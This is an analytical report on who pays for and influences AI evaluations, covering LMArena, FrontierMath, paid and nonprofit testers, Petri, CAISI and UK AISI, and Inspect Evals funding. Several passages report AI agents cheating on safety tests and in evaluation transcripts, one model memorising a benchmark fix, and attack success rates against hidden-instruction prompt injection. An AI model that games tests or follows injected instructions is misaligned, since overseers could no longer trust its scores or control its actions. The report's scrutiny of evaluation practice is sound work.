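LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new people vote. It promised to label a score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes after release, but only if the company had tested more than ten variants at once. Fresh votes reduce the bias gradually. If a model's score combined 3,000 votes from before its selection with 2,000 from afterwards, an 11-point bias would still be between 6 and 7 points. LMArena could remove the bias by discarding the votes that the company used to choose the model.

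The organisers denied favouring large companies. They wrote that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that they had published their policy on unreleased models in March 2024. Their first public replies disappointed the programmer Simon Willison, who thought they had skipped the most interesting point, that a company could enter dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best.

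Most variants are not identical. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Aya model, they scored 1059 and 1097, and some of that gap probably reflects a real difference between the versions. LMArena considers it good if testing helps a company find its best model. That is reasonable if the voters want what other users want. If they don't, the company has found the variant that is best at winning votes, and no number of new votes will correct for that.

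Private testing also gives developers data. The researchers collected 5.9% of users' prompts with one variant on the leaderboard and 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a model as the judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters.

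Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. Most of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say that Cohere began investigating after noticing that its model appeared in fewer contests than rivals' models. Cohere's interest may explain why they investigated, but LMArena did not dispute the count of 27.

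### OpenAI and FrontierMath

LMArena's critics objected to how it treated the companies on its leaderboard. OpenAI had paid for another test, FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support in a revised paper the same day. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the funding.

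Epoch's contract barred it from revealing the source of the money, or OpenAI's access to the data, until around the launch of o3. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, acknowledged that Epoch had made a mistake and wrote that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI could see a large share of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them.

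Epoch then clarified that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. As a safeguard, Epoch was preparing a held-out set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. This does not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. But for four months the best-known result on the benchmark came from the company that owned the questions, and nobody else could check it.

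A held-out set of 50 problems is also a weak test of whether a model was trained on the other problems. If a model solves about 25% of both the held-out problems and 250 others, the standard error of the gap between the two scores is nearly 7 points, so only a gap of about 13 points would stand out clearly from chance. Epoch could have protected itself better by insisting on immediate disclosure and a ban on training in the contract.

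### Developers' own tests

Developers run many more tests than they publish on leaderboards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, lists tests of biological, chemical, hacking and AI self-improvement abilities. For each kind of danger, OpenAI uses some tests to decide whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level and labels others "additional informational assessments". OpenAI therefore writes the tests and decides which of them count towards its own thresholds.

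Outsiders would struggle to repeat these tests because, as Brundage and colleagues note, public information rarely gives the precise conditions. Some of the secrecy is justified, since a company should not publish a good set of questions about biological weapons. It could still let a few outsiders with suitable clearance rerun a sample of the tests and publish how closely the scores agreed.

Companies' safety frameworks, the policies that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks, are unlikely to fill this gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the written commitments of twelve developers with 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Many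 of the commitments left the company free not to act, using phrases such as "may consider" even for pausing development.

These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more than it promises. It may also have a legal reason to promise little. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues observe that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A vague promise is harder to break than a precise one, so a company that commits to specific outside checks takes a risk that vaguer competitors avoid. Higher scores are feasible, since a company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its competitors would score 54%.

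### The case for tests built by developers

A developer still needs accurate tests for its own decisions. An engineer choosing between two versions of a model gains nothing from a test that makes both look better than they are, and a company that misjudges a model's hacking ability may release something that harms its customers. It would then face lawsuits, fines and awkward questions from investors. An outside tester has much less to lose from a faulty harness.

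Developers have also published findings that were unfavourable to themselves. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had memorised a fix from SWE-bench Verified, and abandoned the benchmark even though OpenAI had selected its problems. Anthropic published the hardware experiment that casts doubt on small leads in benchmark scores, including its own, and disclosed the break-ins it had found in old transcripts.

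This evidence is real but selective, because outsiders can count only the embarrassing findings that companies chose to release. The argument from self-interest also supports trusting a company's private results more than its published ones. Its engineers may need accurate results, but its marketing department can pick one good score from the same long list of tests to publish.

Liability can also discourage testing, because a record showing that a company knew about a danger before release can help someone suing it. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to fix the danger, but might also advise it not to run the test. A law requiring certain tests would remove the option of skipping them.

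A developer's own tests are probably good enough for judging everyday product quality, because customers can soon find out whether the developer's claims are true. The tests are a less reliable guide to rare or distant harms, which customers may not notice for years, while the developer benefits commercially from an early launch right away.

### Who pays the outside testers?

According to Kalkar and colleagues, outside tests of a company's unreleased models or internal systems typically happen because the developer invites the tester or pays for the work, and the developer sets the terms either way. An unpaid tester can therefore still have reasons to please the developer, as METR acknowledged after its review of the Hugging Face incident.

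Gray Swan, an AI security company, has tried to separate its public work from its paid work. On 1 December 2026 it launched a public record of how AI models behave on 17 safety benchmarks. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, its researchers write the tests, run each new release on them and publish every result, but keep the questions private. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company pays for these public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private tests to AI developers, so it may be ranking its own customers.

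On the tracker's test of cheating, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke the rules in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places. In August 2024, OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, was joining its board. This doesn't show that the results are wrong, and a gap of 62 points is too large to come from a few generous marks. But Gray Swan also chose the 25 scenarios, and a different selection might have changed the order near the top. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a 95% margin of 1.2% to 7.8%.

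Some evidence also points against favouritism. Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks, yet its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did very badly on the tracker against attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads. Faisal puts the attackers' success rate at 94.3%. If Gray Swan keeps its promise to publish every result, no developer can test several released models on the tracker and show only the best. A developer could still buy private tests beforehand and learn what Gray Swan tends to look for, so Gray Swan should disclose which ranked models belong to paying customers.

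A second tester offers another check. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a safety research group, published its own ranking in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The group tested four leading models under identical conditions to find out what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or hacking attacks. FAR.AI measured cost while Gray Swan measured how often attacks succeeded, so their figures are not directly comparable. But if one ranked a company's safeguards first and the other ranked them last, readers would have reason to look more closely.

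Refusing fees does not free nonprofits from conflicts of interest. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models and builds tools for studying them, reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* also states that it took nothing from the companies themselves, had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026, and accepts no money that gives a funder editorial control.

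These donors may well want tougher scrutiny of their employers. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, raised $7.5 million for AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits. The Decoder reports that some of it came from AI company employees who Brundage says "know where the bodies are buried". But their wealth depends partly on their companies' success. Transluce's figures may also leave out some of this money, because its policy counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. The 38% would not include someone who left a developer with a large shareholding and donated afterwards.

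| Tester | Who pays | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, public tracker | Gray Swan, which also sells private tests to developers (Faisal) | Every result, but not the questions (Gray Swan) |
| Transluce | Donors, including developers' employees (Transluce) | Its findings, with any funding from the developer or its immediate competitors (Transluce) |
| METR, review of the Hugging Face incident | METR, with free use of OpenAI's models | A report from which OpenAI could remove non-public information |

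METR has relied heavily on philanthropy. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors who fund large social projects. Developers also pay for independent work indirectly through the AI Safety Fund, which they and several philanthropies set up in 2023 with more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A grant from a shared fund gives each company less influence than a direct contract would, but a tester that criticised the whole industry might still worry that its next application would be rejected.

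### Testers who change sides

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that these arrangements form a single network. He mapped the links between AI companies, wealthy investors, their charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing groups. The investors own shares in AI companies and fund the charities, the charities fund the testers, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies and environmental auditors had the same ties.

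The forum's independence standard, AEF-1, includes a question about whether anyone on a test is working for the developer or a direct competitor at the time. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) gives examples of what this question misses. One person on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed this publicly, but could still truthfully answer "No" to the AEF-1 question. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR was credited in a report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

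AEF-1 also bars the developer under test from controlling the tester, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, became an embedded assessor at OpenAI in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in it the year before. If Anthropic still owned a stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow Goodfire to do the work. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

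He shows that an opportunity for bias exists, but not that anyone changed a result. His source for the job talks was METR's disclosure, so in that case the tester had told readers more than the standard required. A strict ban on former employees would also exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work. Without adding much burden, the standard could at least cover recent jobs and pending offers, and a tester negotiating for a job could step aside from that company's assessment.

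Testers' dependence on repeated access is harder to regulate. A tester may need the same company's permission next year, and even without a threat, it can see that a harsh report could make permission less likely. Disclosure doesn't help much, because every tester in the same position would disclose the same thing.

### Giving a tool away

A developer can reduce its influence over a test by handing the software to somebody else. In May 2026 Anthropic transferred Petri, its tool for simulating situations in which a model might misbehave, to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Anthropic said it wanted the industry to regard Petri's results as neutral and credible. It compared the move to its donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

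Petri was already open source before the transfer, so outsiders could read and change it. The main difference is that Meridian now controls the official version, including the standard scenarios, the scoring instructions and the recommended judge models. Those choices can affect results, since judge models tend to favour their own answers and a set of scenarios can expose one company's weaknesses more than another's. A competitor that would have hesitated to send improvements to Anthropic may be more willing to send them to a nonprofit.

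Anthropic has run Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and after the transfer it still decides which scenarios to use, how long to test and what to report. A biased selection of results would be just as misleading if the software had a neutral owner. To make Anthropic's published scores more credible, Meridian or another outsider would have to run Petri on Claude and publish everything it found.

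The move also concentrates important tools in one organisation, since Meridian already works on Inspect and Scout. IT Brief New Zealand described the transfer as part of a wider debate about who should control such software. A change in Meridian's priorities could now affect a government institute, several nonprofits and the companies they test.

Meridian's independence therefore deserves the same scrutiny as Transluce's. Its founder, JJ Allaire, came from AISI, so Meridian has a connection to government as well as to Anthropic. In its announcement, Anthropic calls Meridian a nonprofit but does not name Meridian's funders or board, or mention whether any money came with Petri. A nonprofit can still depend on a single donor. Meridian could address these questions by disclosing what share of its income comes from each developer and that developer's employees, who appoints its board, and whether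 a funder can influence which features it builds.

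## Political pressure on government evaluators

A government institute doesn't sell AI models or need developers as paying customers, but it works for elected leaders who want their country's companies to succeed, compete with other states and buy AI for their own departments. An institute with no legal right to access models also has to stay on good terms with developers, much as a private tester does.

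These interests don't always favour the developer. A department that plans to buy a model has good reason to find its faults first, and NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports the evaluation of AI during federal purchasing. Once officials depend on a product, though, they may not want the public to hear about its weaknesses. Parts of government can also disagree about the same developer. In April 2026 The Daily Signal noted that the head of the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, while the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A harsh test result would have suited the Pentagon's leadership but embarrassed the NSA.

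The conflict is probably sharpest in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. A public finding that an American model is dangerous could send customers to a foreign competitor.

### A new mission and changing leadership

In February 2025 the Trump administration was preparing to fire recently hired staff across the government, including at the US AI Safety Institute, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Vice President Vance had just told a summit in Paris, to which the institute's employees were not invited, that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

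When the institute became CAISI that June, it kept its testing work and gained duties that have little to do with measurement. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments, and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. NIST gives the centre almost the same duties today and calls it industry's main point of contact in the government. A damaging report on an American model might give a foreign regulator grounds to restrict that model, so any director would find it hard both to test American models and to guard against foreign regulation of them.

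The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in April 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked at Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over in the meantime. He was still acting director on 8 November, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

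A former Anthropic employee might well favour Anthropic, but Burns could have stepped aside from tests of its models. Removing him altogether during the government's dispute with Anthropic may have made his successors more careful about offending the White House.

### The reported halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* includes the only official response, which neither confirms nor denies the pause but says that "numerous agencies" were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Worried by the report, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Budd, 2026). In May, Commerce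 had already taken down a web page about its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

If officials did order a pause, it was partial or short. CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July, and the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out the same month. The Associated Press therefore overstated the case when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. By 6 December NIST had also listed an item on GLM-5.3, guidance on handling incidents during tests, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

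The gap in CAISI's publications is narrower than the Associated Press suggested, but still important. NIST lists five items on Chinese models since September 2025, but none devoted to an American model since a joint test with Britain in late 2024. Yet CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

Part of this has an innocent explanation. Anyone can download the Chinese models, whereas CAISI gets early copies of American ones through voluntary agreements and may have to keep the results confidential. Even so, the public can read a detailed government account of a Chinese model's poor safeguards but has to rely mostly on the developer for information about an American model's safeguards.

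### A framework the public can't read

President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June. It tells the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to build classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" and, as Budd pointed out, when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Participating companies give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before their first trusted partners receive it. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

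The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes giving the assessments to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. These centres do not depend on developers' money, so they would be more independent of AI companies than many private testers. However, they rely on contracts from the Defense Department, which also buys AI.

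A White House official said in early August that the testing framework was complete and on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The government did not publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for information and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

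It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, since a good set of hacking tasks could help an attacker. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules, because outsiders who cannot see them cannot tell how a company may challenge a result or whether the NSA treats two competitors alike.

### Should the evaluators work closer to the president?

On 12 October Reuters relayed a news report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House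 did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Together these accounts make closer White House control likely, but its extent is unclear. Moving three people is different from putting the whole centre under new management, and NIST still describes the centre as its own.

There is a serious argument for the change. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce and wanted CAISI's leaders closer to the people who make decisions about AI. Supporters told the Associated Press that the centre might also gain prominence and money. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models a few days before the government restricted access to both in June 2026. According to Transformer, the tests had little influence on the decision, which depended more on a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. Evaluators who took part in making the decision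 might have given it a better technical basis.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The centre could reduce that risk by briefing the president privately while publishing its unclassified results on a fixed schedule, without asking his staff for approval. Public accounts of the move mention no such rule.

### Measuring the gap with China

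CAISI's reports on Chinese models are a good place to look for national bias, because the centre serves a competing government and publishes much of its method. To combine many test scores into one, CAISI borrows item response theory from school examinations. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values that best fit the results of 35 models, then rescales them so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. In CAISI's May 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have odds of 10^(199/400), or about 3.1 to 1, which is a 76% chance. GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance.

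CAISI expresses the gap between Chinese and American models in months by finding an older American model of similar ability. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, this was GPT-5, which was about eight months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matches GLM-5.2, released in June, with GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a gap of about six months. For hacking alone, the gap was about four months.

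A single number works best when models are strong or weak across the board. GLM-5.2 was not:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 98% | 96% | 99% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 75% | 87% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, unpublished) | 42% | 61% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | 39% | 48% | 71% |
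| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21% | 38% | 41% |

The choice of tests matters a great deal, because an evaluator who used only the first two would have reported almost no gap. CAISI says it committed to its list of tests before evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro. For GLM-5.2, it kept eight of the nine tests and replaced the other, a set of abstract puzzles, with ExploitBench. It did not explain the change. DeepSeek's model had done badly on the puzzles and GLM-5.2 did badly on ExploitBench, so it is unclear which side the change helped. CAISI could settle such doubts by publishing its list before each evaluation.

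Much of the GLM-5.2 assessment looks fair. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of the company's scores to check for mistakes. It also used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests; without it, GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower. The centre reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that no publicly available attack hijacked it when it worked as an agent. An agency interested only in making Chinese models look bad would probably have left these things out.

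The comparison of safeguards is less informative. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters on, as customers get them, and the Chinese models without added filters, as someone who downloaded them might run them. Both setups are realistic, but the American models were all closed, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from Chinese development and how much from open weights. Including an American open-weight model would have helped, since users could run that without filters too.

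The choice of comparison also affects the cost results. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI excluded American models that performed much worse or charged much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. On the seven tests CAISI compared, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This is useful to a buyer looking for the closest American substitute, but it leaves out the larger savings over more expensive models. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no cost comparison, even though price was one of the model's main attractions. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* cites an estimate that GLM-5.2 offered coding and agent abilities similar to those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost. CAISI's software results cast doubt on whether the abilities are similar, but many customers would accept a weaker model at that price.

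American politicians have also complained that the reports don't cover whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan told CAISI to study this and publish the results where appropriate. In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing those results (Khanna, 2026). The GLM-5.2 assessment doesn't cover censorship or explain why. Budd valued the centre's work partly because it helps American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. Both parties therefore want the centre to look for faults in Chinese models, and this pressure seems more likely to affect which tests it runs than the score on any one of them.

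### Britain's institute

Britain also changed its institute's mission in February 2025, when it renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The narrower mission keeps the institute out of some political arguments, but it also means the institute could miss a hiring model that discriminates against women.

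AISI is part of the government department responsible for developing Britain's AI industry, and it depends on companies voluntarily giving it access to their models. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic on the day it renamed the institute, and one with OpenAI five months later. These agreements cover economic growth and public services as well as security. Ministers who hope a company will invest may be less keen for their own institute to criticise it.

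The institute also has close links to the prime minister. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises him on AI, and its interim director once worked for Britain's communications intelligence agency, according to Transformer. So AISI already has some of the access that supporters of the White House move want for CAISSI. It still publishes unwelcome findings, such as GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks and its own failures in the July incident. Transformer also found that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses identified by AISI and none identified by CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems privately, but the public cannot tell.

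British ministers lose little when their institute, AISI, embarrasses an American company, unless the company responds by withholding its next model. A finding against a system the government had just bought would be a harder test of independence. The July incident is the closest example so far. Outsiders can't count the findings AISI has kept back, just as they can't count a developer's.

### Protections that outsiders could check

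Accountability, as Rost (2026) defines it in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, requires that others can see what a body does, make it justify its conduct and impose consequences. Budd and Khanna could demand a justification from the American centre, but a letter from one member of Congress has little force by itself.

A duty to publish would give such letters more weight. The law could require an institute to list every evaluation it completes, release an unclassified summary by a deadline, and explain anything it removes. Outsiders could then compare how long different results take to appear. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it nine days later. If a critical report on an American model took six months, Congress could ask about that specific delay.

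Legal independence would make it harder to dismiss a director after four days. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress, would write CAISI into law and order a study of moving it out of NIST. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered the departments of Energy, State or War. The Department of War buys AI and is in a dispute with Anthropic, so moving the centre there would replace one conflict of interest with another. A fixed term, with removal only for stated misconduct, would probably protect a director better than a change of department, though that protection would not be tested until the director published something the president disliked.

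A budget fixed for several years would protect the institute from funding cuts made in retaliation for its findings. Legislators could check whether its funding fell after an unwelcome report, but a single cut would be weak evidence of retaliation because budgets change for many reasons.

Open methods are easier to check. CAISI publishes its formula, token budgets and model settings, so a university with enough computing power could download GLM-5.2 and rerun the public tests. Without confidential access, it couldn't rerun PortBench, where GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 36 points.

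Another country's institute could go further by repeating the whole evaluation. Britain and the United States assessed Kimi K3 together, which probably made it harder for either government to influence the result. But a joint report contains only one agreed conclusion, and readers would learn more if each institute chose its settings and recorded its findings before seeing the other's, and if one of the two came from a country less closely allied with Washington. Any institute can repeat an evaluation of an open-weight model. To test an unreleased American model, a foreign institute would need the developer's permission, and in September 2026 the Trump administration asked developers not to give Britain early access.

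## The money and staff needed to keep public tools current

A university or a foreign institute can repeat a government's evaluation only if the test still runs, and keeping tests running takes a lot of work. AISI, CAISI and METR have all used Inspect Evals, the public collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, yet in autumn 2025 its maintainers could not afford enough engineers to keep it in good order.

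### Work that continues after release

A test can stop working even if nobody changes it, because it relies on other people's software. Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that ran Inspect Evals under a contract with AISI, said some tests stopped working entirely when one Hugging Face package moved to version 4.0.0. Other updates change how a test behaves without anyone noticing. Test data can also disappear. Inspect Evals still lists a set of 12,500 competition mathematics problems, with a note that the data was taken down after a copyright complaint.

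Checking the tests takes longer. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of this work. Contributors ran a leading model on part of each new test and compared the score with the published one. They had to investigate any difference of more than 5%. These differences were fairly common because the original researchers often left out details such as the model's exact settings. Reviewers also checked transcripts for broken tools and signs of cheating. Whenever a test changed, someone had to repeat the manual checks.

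To save money, contributors often ran only a random sample of the questions, which could cost up to $100 or cover 10% to 20% of them. If a model's true score is 70% and a contributor tries 100 questions, the standard error is about 4.6 points. If the 5% limit means percentage points, a correct copy of the test will miss the published score by more than that over a quarter of the time, and a faulty copy that lowers scores by 5 points will pass about half the time.

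Looking at the same questions twice is more sensitive. Abbas and colleagues recommend this for comparing two models, and it would also suit a comparison of one test before and after a repair. If d is the difference in score on each of N questions, the standard error of the average difference is:

SD(d) / √N

Say a model answers the same 100 questions on both versions, and gets four right only on the old version and two right only on the new one. Its score drops 2 points, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. With a different 100 questions for each version, the standard error would be about 6.5 points.

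Maintainers also have to add new models and agents, and replace tests that models have mastered. Some of their best-known users sent requests that needed an answer within about 24 hours, so the team tried to keep some engineers' time free.

### A budget for 1.2 posts

Arcadia Impact expected £53,000 from AISI for September to November 2025. It had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time posts and asked for 3.0, but ended up with enough for 1.2. AISI's budget was tight, and a new requirement to take 20% value-added tax out of the contract reduced the amount further.

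The maintainers had promised contributors a first reply within three days. They calculated that meeting their targets more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineers' work, apparently per week, but they expected to have fewer than 45.

Six people at AISI and two at CAISI sent detailed feedback that September. Some tests crashed, and others gave a score even when a tool was misconfigured or the agent had cheated. Users did not trust the tests enough to skip their own checks, so several teams duplicated work. Users also wanted to change scorers and sandboxes without editing the source code, and to run hundreds of copies at once.

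Arcadia Impact reported these complaints in a funding appeal, so it had a reason to emphasise them. The appeal also includes plenty of praise. One AISI researcher called the collection core to his work, and an outside contributor usually had his changes reviewed within a day. The complaints and the praise are both believable, since a small team can review volunteers' changes quickly and still have no time for larger repairs.

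The maintainers asked donors for $50,000 and got it. This brought the budget for the three months to about £90,000, enough for roughly three staff posts. A full year at that level would cost about £360,000. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, contributed $10,000 from a fund he helps to distribute, but argued that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or even millions.

### Fewer checks on new tests

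Inspect Evals had more than 70 evaluations in July 2025 and more than 90 that September. By June 2026 AISI was advertising more than 200, but this probably overstates the growth, because the figure matches the number of tasks rather than implementations. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* lists more than 200 tasks in more than 120 implementations. Counted by implementation, as before, the collection had grown by about a third since September.

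On 8 May 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting code for new tests into the single shared package, because they could no longer keep up quality and compatibility. Test authors now keep the code themselves and submit a short file that points to one fixed version of it. Each test installs separately, so an update to one can't break another. The maintainers compare the change to one at Helm, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes, whose collection of packages also outgrew one shared repository.

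The register has looser quality standards than the old collection. A program checks that the code exists and is pinned to a specific version. Anthropic's Claude then checks that the description matches the code, that the task has the parts it needs to run, and that nothing in it steals passwords or mines cryptocurrency. Inspect Evals no longer requires authors to meet its guidelines on validity and scoring, though it plans to show users how well each test follows them. A government tester will find more tests in the register but may have to check each one more carefully before relying on it.

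Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, was maintaining the inspect-evals collection by 23 November 2026, when version 0.30.0 came out. According to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the project now accepts code changes only from people it has approved in advance, but anyone else can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it. The listing names no current funder.

Money explains only part of this retreat. When one package holds more than 120 tests, some will need conflicting versions of other software, no matter how many engineers work on it. But a larger team could have moved to the register and still checked each new test's scores against the published ones.

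### What the institutes can spend

AISI has much more money than the project it was funding. Its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), plans to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26. DSIT (2025) describes this as enough to maintain current operations. If prices rose by 2% a year, the 2029/30 budget would buy about 16% less than the 2025/26 budget.

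The American centre, CAISI, has far less. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), sent to congressional budget leaders, puts CAISI's allocation for fiscal year 2026 at $10 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a base of $11 million and requests $16 million more, for a total of $27 million, even though it would cut NIST's overall budget by more than half. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's total at $28 million, probably because they include an adjustment for inflation.

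| | UK AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Recent budget | £66 million in 2025/26 | $10 million in fiscal 2026 |
| Planned or requested | £60 million a year to 2029/30 | $27 million in fiscal 2027 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | 34 extra posts requested |
| Models tested or evaluations completed | More than 30 models | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |

The British staff and model counts come from DSIT's 2025–26 annual report. At about $1.35 to the pound, AISI's planned budget is roughly seven times the American centre's base budget and three times what the centre would have with the increase. AISI also does a lot of research, so not all of the difference is spending on tests.

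By 12 November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year, Congress had not approved the American increase, and the Commerce spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still a draft. NIST planned to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. The money would also pay for research and for tests whose results stay confidential, so each extra report would cost less than the $4 million found by dividing the increase by four.

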